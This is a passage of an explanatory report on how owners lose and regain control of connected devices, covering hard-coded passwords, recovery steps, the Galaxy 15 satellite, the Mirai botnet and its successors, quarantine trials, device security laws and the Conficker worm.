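# How owners lose control of connected machines through weak security, and when they cannot get it back

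## What it means to control a connected machine

A connected machine is a device with a computer inside it that exchanges data with other computers over a network. Examples include home cameras, routers, storage drives, cars and the controllers in an electricity substation. Owners like being able to watch and direct these machines from a distance, but remote access also lets strangers try to do the same. Since 2008, owners have repeatedly lost control of their machines because of weak security. Some got it back by pulling out a plug, others only after the police or the maker stepped in, and some never did. These cases are relevant to the wider assumption that people will always be able to correct or stop the machines they build, including AI systems.

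The owner, for these purposes, is the person or organisation that bought the machine and is entitled to decide what it does. Control consists of four powers:

- giving the machine commands, and refusing commands from anyone else
- seeing the machine's true state, including what software it is running
- restoring software that the owner has reason to trust
- stopping the machine or disconnecting it

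Three of these have rough counterparts in official guidance. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes mechanisms to protect a computer's built-in software against unauthorised changes, detect such changes and recover from them. The list does not include stopping the machine, perhaps because anyone standing next to an ordinary computer can switch it off.

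### The four powers in a home camera

Suppose a family buys a camera whose maker wrote an administrator password into the firmware, the built-in software that runs the device. Firmware is stored in memory chips that keep their contents when the power goes off. NIST points out that owners may update it rarely or never during a device's life. Because the password is part of the firmware, the family may have no way to change it.

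Some cameras are sold with built-in logins that an attacker can use. CISA's *PTZOptics and Other Pan-Tilt-Zoom Cameras*, a June 2025 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, covers motorised cameras used mostly by businesses and public bodies. On some models, the administrator passwords are easy to crack, and the user cannot change them or switch off the remote login service that accepts them. One of the accounts has root access, which allows any change to the device. NVD's *CVE-2026-58453 Detail*, a July 2026 entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes a Wi-Fi camera with a built-in login that gives an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network access to its video. This type of flaw is common. GCVE's *Use of Hard-coded Credentials* lists 2,441 recorded flaws in which a maker built a password or cryptographic key into a product.

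The family can give its camera commands but cannot stop other people from doing so, and this was true when they bought it, before anyone had broken in. Anyone who learns the password has at least as much control as the family. The maker also has access through the update channel, which a device uses to fetch and install new software. Whoever controls that channel can change everything the camera does. The internet provider can block traffic to the camera but cannot give it commands.

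Owners cannot easily see a camera's true state, because it has no screen and they see only what an app displays. In a Dutch laboratory study, *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people official advice to check for updates and had them try it on bestselling devices, including a camera. Only 38 of 84 attempts established whether the device's firmware was current. In another 19, the participant updated the phone app and mistakenly believed the job was done. An intruder with root access sees far more than the owner does, and can alter what the owner sees. The internet provider can notice that a household's connection is sending hostile traffic, often before the household does, but it usually cannot tell which device is responsible.

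Owners depend mostly on the maker to restore trusted software, since nobody else normally publishes firmware for the camera. PTZOptics had fixes available when the 2025 advisory came out. The three other companies whose cameras the advisory covered, ValueHD, multiCAM Systems and SMTAV, did not respond to CISA, and their customers had no fix to install.

The family can stop the camera by unplugging it. An intruder with root access can stop it too, and may be able to disable it permanently. The internet provider has a cruder version of this power, because it can cut off the whole household. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a European provider in which customers with infected devices were randomly assigned to quarantine, where only a short list of websites worked, to a warning by email, or to no notice at all. After 14 days,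 92% of the quarantined group were clean, against 77% of the email group and 74% of those who received no notice. The email had no measurable effect. Quarantine did, but it left some customers who ran small businesses from home unable to work.

### From a weak password to a botnet

Default credentials are a user name and password that a factory or installer sets and that many devices share. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) distinguishes makers that give each user a random password from makers that put the same user name and password on every device. When every device has the same pair, one leaked or guessed password gives access to all of them. The family's camera is a severe case because its owner cannot change the default credentials.

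Intruders usually rely on automated programs that try known passwords on millions of internet addresses and install malware wherever one works, rather than targeting a particular family. An infected camera then contacts a command server, a computer from which hijacked machines get their instructions. A group of machines controlled this way is called a botnet, and the best known is Mirai. The camera may keep filming normally, so the owner has no reason to check it.

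Because a hijacked camera has to call in, defenders sometimes take control of an address that hijacked machines contact and put their own server there, called a sinkhole. This cuts the machines off from the attackers and lets the defenders count them. The provider in the quarantine experiment learned of its infected customers from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that watches sinkholes among other sources. A sinkhole stops the attacker from controlling the camera but does not clean it or change its password, so the next person who tries that password can still log in.

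Malware is harder to remove if it is persistent, meaning it can survive a restart, a reset or a software update. Most malware on household devices has sat in working memory, which empties when the power goes off. Persistent malware puts itself among the stored system files and runs again when the device starts. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) studied QSnatch, persistent malware that infects network storage drives made by QNAP. The study followed 228 infected customers of a Dutch provider and estimated that 30% of QSnatch infections were still there after six months. On average, these infections lasted five times as long as those that lived only in memory. Some of that delay came from late notices, because the provider was changing its systems. Customers tended to clean up soon after they were notified, but they needed the notice because a power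 cut would not remove the malware.

### The ladder of recovery

An owner who suspects an intrusion has seven remedies, listed here roughly from the easiest to the most drastic. Each can fail in a different way.

1. Restart. This clears malware that lives only in memory. Persistence defeats it, and so does quick reinfection. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai in a laboratory and restarted them, and none showed signs of infection afterwards. Back on the internet with their old passwords, all but one caught it again within an hour, a router in under two minutes. The exception was a camera that refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong guess. In real homes reinfection was oddly rare, 5 of 97 customers in five months, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

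2. Password change. This shuts out people who know the old password. It is useless when the password is fixed in the firmware, and when malware records the new one, as QSnatch did with a counterfeit login page. Owners also change the wrong password. In 50 of 84 attempts the participants whom van Harten and colleagues observed arrived at the password for their online account with the maker, which does not govern the device's own login, and in 49 of those they concluded that they had followed the advice.

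3. Patch. A patch is an update that closes a known flaw. There may be none, because the maker does not respond or because the product has passed its end of support, the date after which the maker stops issuing security updates. Malware can interfere with the update channel as well: QSnatch rewrote the address from which the drive fetched new firmware. And a patch closes the way in without necessarily removing whatever came through it earlier.

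4. Factory reset. This erases the owner's settings and restores the original ones, which may include the original password. It generally leaves the firmware as it is, so malware stored there stays. Resetting a drive did not remove QSnatch.

5. Reinstalled firmware. The owner overwrites the built-in software with a clean copy. This is the remedy that reaches persistent malware, and it is laborious. QNAP's instructions for QSnatch ran to 84 separate actions. The Dutch provider cut them to nine steps, which had customers download the firmware through a web browser and install it by hand, since they could not rely on the drive's own update channel. Reinstallation fails if the maker publishes no clean copy, or if the damage goes so deep that the device no longer accepts one.

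6. Replacement. A new device solves the problem unless it has the same flaw, and a different brand name is no guarantee. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, relayed a report that recorders and cameras from several vendors ran firmware derived from one Chinese company's product, with the same fixed root password in all of them. It could not confirm this with the company. The cameras in the 2025 advisory have a similar family tree.

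7. Disconnection. This works on almost anything, provided the owner knows which machine to unplug, can reach it and can do without it. About 40% of the quarantined customers told their provider that they had disconnected a device. Roughly a third said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for a camera.

Few owners finish cleaning up an infected device. *Am I Infected?* (2025) cites a survey of 17 people who had one, and four of them completed every step they were supposed to take.

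Newer products make some of this unnecessary. Van Harten and colleagues found no shared factory password on any of the six bestselling devices they examined. The one factory-set code they found, on a printer, was unique to that unit. The European standard for consumer devices now requires passwords to be unique or chosen by the user, and the United Kingdom has made that rule law. These rules apply to newly sold products. Older ones will stay in homes for years, and owners can't easily tell which kind they have.

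### Four outcomes

People call all of these losses "hacking", which hides differences that decide what getting the machine back would even involve.

An intruder may control the machine. Defenders can then act against the person giving it orders, by seizing the command server or making an arrest, as well as against the malware.

A machine may also be running hostile code that nobody directs. The operators have gone to prison, lost their servers or moved on, but the copies already in circulation keep running as programmed, which can include spreading. An arrest at this point does not stop the code, and the machines stay infected until somebody cleans them or they wear out.

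A third possibility is that the attacker disables the machine. Engineers call a device "bricked" when its software is so badly damaged that it no longer starts. Nobody can then control it, including the attacker. According to the abstract of NIST's guidelines, reproduced in the Firmware Security blog post *NIST SP 800-193*, an attack on firmware could leave a system inoperable, perhaps permanently, or dependent on the original manufacturer to reprogram it. The owner usually has to replace the machine.

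Finally, the owner may never have had full control of the machine. This is the case with the family's camera and any device sold with a backdoor, a hidden way in that bypasses the normal login. Much of the ladder depends on returning the machine to an earlier, clean state. These products never had one, so a factory reset restores the security hole.

The same machine can pass through several of these conditions. For example, an intruder can easily take over a camera that a family never fully controlled, and may later abandon or wreck it.

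### Galaxy 15, a loss with no attacker

Owners can also lose control without anyone taking it. On 5 April 2010 Galaxy 15, a television satellite operated by Intelsat, stopped responding to commands from the ground. It stayed pointed at the Earth and kept relaying signals while it drifted east towards other companies' satellites. Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands in response, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010). The company then tried a stronger signal, meant to overload the power system and force a shutdown, but that also failed, leaving Intelsat with none of the four powers.

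The remaining way to regain control of Galaxy 15 depended on its design. Spinning wheels kept the satellite correctly pointed, but without help from the ground they would eventually absorb all the momentum they could hold. The satellite would then turn away, its solar panels would no longer face the sun, and its battery would run flat. Engineers expected this in August, but it took until December. *Runaway Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Continues to Pose Interference Threat* (de Selding, 2010) attributes the delay partly to the satellite's passages through the Earth's shadow, which slowed the build-up of momentum. *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) dates the loss of pointing to mid-December. On 23 December the battery drained completely and the command unit reset, "as it was designed to do", according to Intelsat's statement in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. Soon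 afterwards the satellite began accepting commands, and controllers could check its condition for the first time since April.

The damage was slight. Galaxy 15 passed 15 other satellites with minimal interference, and Intelsat put its operational costs at under $1 million, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*. The Secure World Foundation (2011) told a United Nations committee of one brief outage in a weather data feed. The damage was limited largely because Intelsat had a spare satellite for its customers and rival operators moved their own satellites and signals out of the way. Accounts of the cause differ, though neither involves an attacker. After the recovery, an Intelsat vice president pointed to the firmware in the command system and said that nobody had established a direct link to a solar flare. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself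 down* (2022) says the company later traced the fault to an electrostatic discharge.

A restart, the most basic recovery step, restored the machine after commands had failed, but nobody on the ground could trigger one. It worked because the builder, Orbital Sciences, had designed the command unit to reset after losing power. Orbital had also reproduced the fault on the ground and confirmed that a shutdown would clear it. It helped a great deal that nobody was working against the recovery. An intruder inside the command system would have had more than eight months to alter the software that loaded after the reset.

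Orbital changed its later spacecraft so that the same fault could not leave one drifting with its transmitters on. Galaxy 15 failed again in 2022. According to Intelsat's notice to the US regulator, quoted in *Intelsat's Galaxy 15 goes rogue* (Forrester, 2022), the company lost its command link on 10 August, regained command by another path on 14 August and lost it again the next day. This time the satellite's broadcasting equipment shut itself down on 31 August, because its designers had set it to do so after a certain period without a command. Intelsat still could not steer the satellite.

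## The Mirai botnet and devices with factory passwords

In August 2016, malware called Mirai began taking over home cameras and routers that accepted factory passwords. Restarting a device removed Mirai, much as a restart revived Intelsat's Galaxy 15 satellite. But nobody was trying to keep Intelsat out, whereas Mirai's attackers could take over a device again within minutes.

Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 history by a company that scans the internet, traces the Mirai malware to the business of hosting computer games. Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a firm that sold Minecraft server operators protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic so that real users cannot reach it. The firm also launched such attacks to create demand for its protection. Jha and White brought in Dalton Norman to help build a botnet for these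 attacks. They needed many machines, but the computing power of each one hardly mattered.

### How Mirai spread

An infected device sent probes to random internet addresses to find machines that offered Telnet, an old remote login service. When one answered, the malware tried ten logins picked at random from a built-in list. Accounts of the list's length vary, but in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) counted 62 pairs of user names and passwords in the published source code, with 46 different passwords.

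As soon as an infected device logged in to another device, it sent that device's address and password to a server that the attackers ran. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, checked what kind of processor the device had and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file, hid under a random name, and shut down rival malware and the device's remote-login services. It then scanned for more devices while waiting for commands.

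None of this required a newly discovered flaw. An older malware family, BASHLITE, had already spread by guessing logins from a list of 6 user names and 14 passwords. Mirai's developers reused most of that list, added logins for particular home devices and wrote a much faster scanner.

The first scan came from a single address at a US hosting company on 1 August 2016 and lasted about two hours. The Mirai botnet appeared about 40 minutes later. It had 834 devices scanning within a minute, 11,000 infections within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. Early on it doubled roughly every 75 minutes, slower than the Windows worms Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (9 minutes). The researchers suggest that weak hardware, password guessing or a bottleneck at the loader slowed its spread.

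### How many devices, and which

Antonakakis and colleagues measured the botnet by monitoring traffic to 4.7 million unused internet addresses from July 2016 to February 2017. Nobody has much reason to contact an unused address, so the traffic that arrives there is mostly scanning. Mirai's probes were easy to identify because a field that normally holds a random number contained the target's address. The researchers recorded 116.2 billion such packets, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

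Those packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but one camera can account for several of them because home connections change address from time to time. To estimate the number of infected devices, the researchers therefore counted how many were scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 infections in September 2016, peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and fell to around 100,000 by late February 2017.

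The peak came from a new variant that, on 26 November, began exploiting a flaw in the service internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. It knocked more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline, according to Censys. The earlier, steady level better shows what a list of 62 factory logins could achieve by itself.

To identify the infected devices, the researchers compared their addresses with internet-wide scans that record what each device sends back when contacted. They could label only 31.5% of the responses. Most of the devices they identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The makers with the most infected devices included Dahua, Huawei and ZTE. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of all infections.

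The team also collected 1,028 samples of the malware, some from devices set up as decoys. Akamai, a company that protects websites, ran a program that posed as an infected device and logged the commands it received. From late September to February, the program recorded 15,194 attacks, many on game servers.

The attacks that made Mirai famous came early:

- Krebs on Security, a blog that had been reporting on attacks for hire, received 623 gigabits of traffic per second on 21 September 2016. That was 35 times the average for attacks on the site. In a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses, 96.4% matched devices that the researchers had seen scanning for Mirai.
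- OVH, a French hosting company, came under attack from 18 September. The study attributes this to the same original botnet, but had no traffic records from OVH to check.
- Dyn, whose servers translate website names into internet addresses, suffered a series of attacks on 21 October that disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others. Here only 71% of the attacking addresses matched, so other machines may have taken part. The attackers' orders also named PlayStation systems, and the researchers think gaming was the real target.

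Dyn reported tens of millions of Mirai IP addresses in its interim report, according to Krebs on Security (2016). That is far more than any hourly count of infected devices, probably in large part because home IP addresses change.

### Why owners could not keep their devices

Owners had little reason to suspect anything. Most infected devices scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, far too little to slow a household's connection, and their attacks harmed other people. Çetin and colleagues studied customers of a Dutch provider whose notice told them, "You probably have not noticed anything yet."

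A restart stopped Mirai even on the one device in the laboratory tests that kept a copy of the malware file in permanent storage. But the old password still worked, so the hundreds of thousands of infected machines scanning for devices with such passwords could infect the device again.

Changing the password would have closed that route, but on some devices the owner could not change the one that mattered. The security firm Flashpoint found a fixed password in circuit boards that the Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai supplied to many brands of camera and video recorder. Owners could set a new password on the device's web page, but this had no effect on the account that Mirai used. "A user cannot feasibly change this password," Flashpoint's Zach Wikholm told Krebs on Security.

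### The Xiongmai recall

Three days after the Dyn attack, Xiongmai promised a recall. Krebs on Security reported that it would cover millions of devices, mainly network cameras. Dark Reading's *Chinese Firm Defends Webcam Security After DDoS Attacks* (2016) describes a recall of thousands of webcams sold in the United States before April 2015. Xiongmai said it had fixed the problem in September 2015 by switching Telnet off in new products. It also blamed customers for not changing the default password and threatened to sue its critics.

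Two years later, Wikholm told Krebs on Security (2018) that the recall had never happened. The blog was hardly neutral, since Mirai had attacked it and Xiongmai had threatened it with legal action, but its account also draws on a separate investigation by the Austrian firm SEC Consult. SEC Consult scanned 2% of the possible device numbers on Xiongmai's remote-viewing service and estimated that about 9 million devices were online. The administrator account had a blank password by default. Even after an owner changed it, someone could still watch the video through a second, undocumented account.

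SEC Consult also found that the devices did not check whether an update came from Xiongmai. An attacker could therefore install altered firmware that a restart, the one remedy that worked against Mirai, would not remove. Xiongmai had seven months' notice before SEC Consult published the findings. It replied that it had removed the undocumented account from firmware issued after August 2018 and would soon delete Telnet. SEC Consult's Johannes Greil said he had seen none of the promised fixes.

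A recall would have been difficult even for a willing company. More than 100 brands sold Xiongmai's hardware, about half of them had no website, and few of the products carried Xiongmai's name. Owners would have had to realize that a recall notice from a company they had never heard of applied to their recorder.

Deutsche Telekom's customers did much better because their provider knew which routers they had and could update them remotely, which it did soon after the November attack. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that the attackers had got in through the same remote-management system. The customers recovered because the company had more power over their routers than they did and chose to use it well.

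### The quarantine trial

The best evidence that ordinary owners can regain control comes from the randomised trial of quarantine by Çetin and colleagues. Their paper describes the internet provider only as European, but *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) places the cleanup in the Netherlands. Providers are well placed to run such cleanups because more than 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses the researchers observed worldwide belonged to home broadband networks, and only the provider can tell which customer is behind an address.

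A quarantined customer who opened a web browser saw a page explaining the infection and listing steps to take. The 41 web domains that still worked included online banking, webmail and a forum for elderly people. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to fix the problem, though they lost this option after two quarantines in 30 days. Anyone who did nothing got the connection back after 30 days.

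The trial ran from November 2017 to April 2018. The table also includes three groups that the researchers observed without random assignment.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved notice (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, original notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
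| Provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

After five days the gap had widened, with 88% of the quarantined group clean, compared with 55% of the email group and 60% of the group that received no notice. The difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The researchers counted customers as clean only if no sign of infection appeared for a further 21 days, so those whose devices were restarted but quickly reinfected with Mirai did not count.

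These groups are small. Of the 40 quarantined customers, 37 were clean after two weeks, about seven more than if they had cleaned up at the same rate as customers who received no notice. The larger benefit of quarantine was that customers cleaned up sooner.

Most infections in the comparison group ended without any help from the provider. About 37% of them appeared only once or twice and disappeared within an hour. People switch devices off, which clears malware held in memory. Business customers may have done worse because their equipment is more likely to run all the time. Switching devices off does not explain the puzzlingly low rate of reinfection.

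Interviews help explain why email failed. Only 8 of the 16 people interviewed from the email group remembered receiving the message, and some recipients thought it was a scam. All 18 people interviewed from the improved quarantine group had received and read their notification. Many customers misunderstood the problem but still did something useful. Those who ran a virus scanner on their PC took longer to get rid of the infection, but about 90% of them did so within two weeks, the same share as other customers.

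A device counted as clean was not necessarily back under its owner's control. Many quarantined customers had simply disconnected a device, and some of those devices may have stayed disconnected. Mirai was also easy to remove because a restart cleared it, and the researchers expected lower cleanup rates once malware could survive a restart.

Few providers quarantine infected customers, because running the system costs money, the benefits go mostly to people outside the network, and annoyed customers can leave. Six of the 137 quarantined customers threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

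### A check-up service in Japan

Under Japan's national NOTICE scheme, a government research institute looks for vulnerable or infected devices, and participating providers warn the owners. The study *Am I Infected?* tested a different approach, in which owners request a check themselves. Yokohama National University launched a free website in February 2022 that tells visitors whether their internet address has recently sent traffic typical of infected devices. It also scans for known weaknesses.

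Over 27 months, 114,747 people used a service that checks for infected and vulnerable devices. It found infections for 171 of them and vulnerable devices for 417. Of the 171 users with infections, 67 checked again at least a day later, the minimum wait for a reliable result, and the service found no infection for 59 of them.

Those 59 are 88% of the users who returned but only 35% of everyone told of an infection. What happened to the others is unknown. Not all 59 cleanups can be credited to the website, since 74% of the Dutch customers who received no notice also got rid of their infections within two weeks. The website's users were also self-selected, because they had gone looking for a security check.

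The follow-up survey helps explain why some users did not try to remove the malware. Among 13 infected users whose cleanup the researchers could not confirm, 7 had not tried anything, but only one of those seven saw no need to. Others did not know how, found it too difficult or could not afford a replacement. One user whose device was found to be clean had only renamed the Wi-Fi network. The researchers suspect that this caused a restart, which removed the malware.

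### Mirai's descendants in 2026

Jha, White and Norman all pleaded guilty and agreed to help the FBI, but their convictions could not stop the copies of their program that other people were already running. One of the three had posted the source code on a hacking forum at the end of September 2016. By February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish 33 groups of command servers with no shared infrastructure, and some of the operators were attacking one another.

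*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) explains that many later variants, including Mozi, also survive a restart. Owners of devices infected with these variants can no longer clear the malware by restarting, which had been the weakness that helped them most.

Taking down command servers has had limited effect on Mirai's largest recent descendants, Aisuru and Kimwolf. The US Justice Department announced an operation against both in March 2026. According to Censys, only 9% of Aisuru's known server addresses remained afterward, but within four months the total was more than double what it had been before the operation. Anyone can contribute to the public database behind that count, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the exact number. Censys also cites Nokia, a network company that took part in the operation, which reported that Kimwolf had split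 into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia put the number of devices active in DDoS attacks each day at 8 to 9 million, up from roughly 1 million.

The Dysphoria botnet appeared in early 2026 and grew out of two earlier malware families, one of them the Mirai offshoot fbot. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026), an August alert to network operators, listed about 296,000 compromised devices. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star*, a joint report with China's national computer emergency team, counted up to 239,000 a day outside China in July and at most 1,801 a day inside it. Dysphoria alone is now about as large as Mirai was in September 2016, though the counting methods differ. Like Mirai, it spreads mainly by guessing weak passwords.

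Dysphoria is harder to disrupt than Mirai was. Infected devices find their command servers through names recorded on a blockchain, and defenders cannot simply take over those names to redirect the devices to a server they control. Since June, Dysphoria has also used some infected machines to relay commands to others. The malware on those machines sends the home router a request to open 155 entry points so that outside traffic can reach the malware. An owner with one hijacked camera may then also have a router that lets in traffic from strangers.

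A newer descendant of Mirai, Evooo1Bot, has been active since July 2026. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Fortinet but gives no estimate of the botnet's size. Evooo1Bot reuses Mirai's attack code and adds a range of exploits, the oldest for a flaw recorded in 2007. Its most important addition is a relay that lets the attacker send traffic through the owner's connection, so the traffic appears to come from the owner when someone traces it.

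Owners cannot fix many of the weaknesses these botnets use, because consumer firmware usually comes as a single package that only the maker can change. Device makers often build on software supplied with the chip and never update it. In July 2026 Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005.

### Laws against factory passwords

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 addresses the flaw that Mirai exploited. Since 29 April 2024, any password on a new consumer device must be unique to that unit or chosen by the user. Unique passwords may not follow an easily guessed sequence. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report security flaws and say how long they will provide updates. Importers and retailers have duties too, which matters for products like Xiongmai's because the company that built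 the electronics may be on another continent and not named on the label. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers a wider range of hardware and software. It requires products to be secure in their default configuration, to have suitable protection against unauthorised access, and to let owners reset them to their original state. A factory reset would then be far more useful, because it would no longer restore a password that everyone knows. Makers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, but the design requirements do not apply until 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those requirements unless someone substantially modifies them.

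Federal rules in the United States are less strict. A 2020 law sets standards for connected devices that the government buys, and the security label for consumer products is voluntary, as Censys notes.

There is little evidence yet that any of this has reduced infections. The six bestselling devices that van Harten and colleagues examined are an encouraging sign, but they provide little evidence about the cheap end of the market, and the study cannot separate the effect of the law from other pressures on makers. The European design rules are too recent to have had a measurable effect. Older devices will slow any fall in botnet counts. The three countries with the most Mirai infections in 2016 are also outside both Britain and the EU, so device owners there will benefit only if makers ship the safer versions to them too.

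## Conficker and Mozi, two infections that outlasted their operators

Mirai remained active after its creators pleaded guilty because other people were running copies of it. Some infections continue with nobody in charge. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. He had designed it to attract little attention, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many were too slow to use. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. The worm could not receive orders, so Morris could not recall it, and administrators had to clean their machines by hand.

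That took only days, largely because the internet was small and professionals looked after most of its computers. Conficker, released in 2008, and Mozi, which appeared in 2019, each infected more than a million machines, many of them in homes. Unlike the Morris worm, both could receive commands from their operators, and both kept running for years after those operators were gone.

### How Conficker found its orders

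Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had patched the flaw it used four weeks earlier, ahead of the usual monthly schedule, because the flaw could let one infected computer infect others without anyone clicking on anything. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security. A second version, released in late December, also spread on USB drives and by guessing passwords for shared folders.

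Most earlier botnets fetched their orders from a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker's authors replaced the fixed addresses with a calculation. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker’s Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009), took the first two versions apart and worked out the steps:

1. The infected computer asks a popular website for today's date.
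2. It feeds the date into a formula that produces 250 random-looking web addresses.
3. It tries those addresses every two or three hours, depending on the version.
4. If a server at one of them offers a file, the computer checks the file's digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. It runs the file only if the signature is valid.

Every computer infected with the same version of Conficker produced the same 250 addresses on any given day. Conficker's operators could run the formula too, so they needed to register only one address in advance to reach the whole botnet, while defenders had to block all 250 every day.

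Conficker's signature check blocked commands from anyone but its operators. Defenders who registered the day's addresses could count the infected computers that connected, but could not make them delete the worm. This ruled out the remedy police later used on PlugX, malware that removes itself when its command server sends the instruction.

Conficker also disabled most of what an owner would use to notice or remove it. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, the worm switched off Windows' automatic updates, built-in malware scanner and error reports. Later versions stopped antivirus programs from fetching updates. Conficker also reset Windows' restore points, which are saved copies of the system from before a problem began. It ran inside an ordinary Windows process and hid itself from the list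 of services. It closed the flaw it had come through, except to other copies of itself.

An owner could still use the computer and switch it off, but the worm had taken away the ability to see the machine's true state and to restore trusted software. Owners who never tried to do either would not have known they had lost these abilities.

### Cutting off the authors

A small company, Support Intelligence, began registering about 500 of Conficker's addresses a day at its own expense, which was unsustainable. In February 2009 Microsoft, ICANN, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the registries that manage endings such as .com and .org formed what became the Conficker Working Group. The registries blocked the addresses or let researchers point them at sinkholes.

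Conficker's creators responded within weeks. On 20 February Microsoft received reports of a new version that would start choosing from 50,000 addresses a day on 1 April. The addresses used about 110 endings, most of them run by individual countries, and the group had less than three weeks to get those countries' registries to cooperate. Some registries refused to block anything without a court order. The new version could also pass files directly between infected computers. Piscitello concludes that blocking addresses does not scale, because longer lists increase the chance of a mistake and the number of organisations that must cooperate.

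The group still blocked most of the addresses. Two mistakes in March let the worm's authors reach part of the botnet, and The Rendon Group estimates that nearly a million computers moved to the new version. In April the authors used those computers to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and close to a million people bought it. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the sales. In January of that year, Chapman (2011) reported in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* that the worm's author was still at large and that the worm remained on more than five million computers.

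Members of the Working Group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author out of the infected computers and their biggest failure was not cleaning them. They had published several removal tools but had no power to make anyone use them.

### Counting the machines that were left

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly Conficker was cleaned up in 62 countries. Conficker was an unusually good test because its creators had abandoned it and all the relevant patches were out by early 2009, so the later decline mostly reflected what owners did and what help they got. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected.

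The sinkhole recorded internet addresses, which don't give a reliable count of machines because, as with Mirai, one device could appear under several addresses. This also distorts comparisons between countries. Dutch subscribers could keep the same address for months, while German ones typically got a new address every 24 hours. If one infected computer in each country called in daily for a week, the Dutch one would appear once in the week's list and the German one seven times, so Germany would seem to have seven times as many infected computers.

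Shared addresses cause the opposite error. Some providers put many customers behind a single address, so a group of infected computers looks like one. The researchers concluded that this practice was widespread in India, so they left the country out.

These errors can be large. By late January 2009 Porras and colleagues had recorded 4.7 million addresses for Conficker's first version, but they estimated that fewer than 1 million machines were active. For the second version they had recorded 6.7 million addresses and estimated fewer than 3 million active machines. They thought press reports at the time had probably overstated the outbreak.

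Asghari and colleagues dealt with changing addresses by counting the addresses seen each hour, much as the Mirai researchers later did, and averaging the counts. This method misses any computer that is switched off or makes no contact during that hour, so the total is too low. But if it misses about the same share each time, the measured rate of decline is still accurate.

### How long the decline takes

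In most countries infections grew until around the end of 2010, when Conficker seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described the decline with a standard formula for exponential decay:

infections after t weeks = H × e^(−γt)

Here H is the number of infections at the peak and γ (gamma) is the weekly rate of decay. The median γ across the countries was 0.009, or just under 1% a week. At that rate, about 63% of infections (e^(−0.468)) remain after 52 weeks, a fall of 37% a year. Infections halve in ln 2 ÷ 0.009, or 77 weeks. They fall from a million to a thousand in ln 1,000 ÷ 0.009, or about 768 weeks, which is nearly 15 years.

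The table shows the same calculation for slower and faster countries.

| Weekly decay rate | Fall in a year | Time to halve | Time from a million to a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (slow countries) | 23% | 139 weeks | 27 years |
| 0.009 (median) | 37% | 77 weeks | 15 years |
| 0.0133 (near the fast end) | 50% | 52 weeks | 10 years |

Starting from about a million infections in 2014, the median rate of decline would bring the total down to a thousand in about 2029. That is probably too optimistic worldwide, because the countries with slow declines account for a growing share of the remaining infections. If two countries started with 500,000 infections each, one declining at the slow rate in the table and the other at the fast rate, the slow country would have about 37,000 left after ten years and the fast one about 500. Their combined total would be about four times what the median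 rate predicts.

In many countries, the Conficker worm declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it infected. People with infected computers were apparently slower than average to replace them. The researchers also suggest that some of the remaining machines were forgotten embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) with no regular user.

### National cleanup centres

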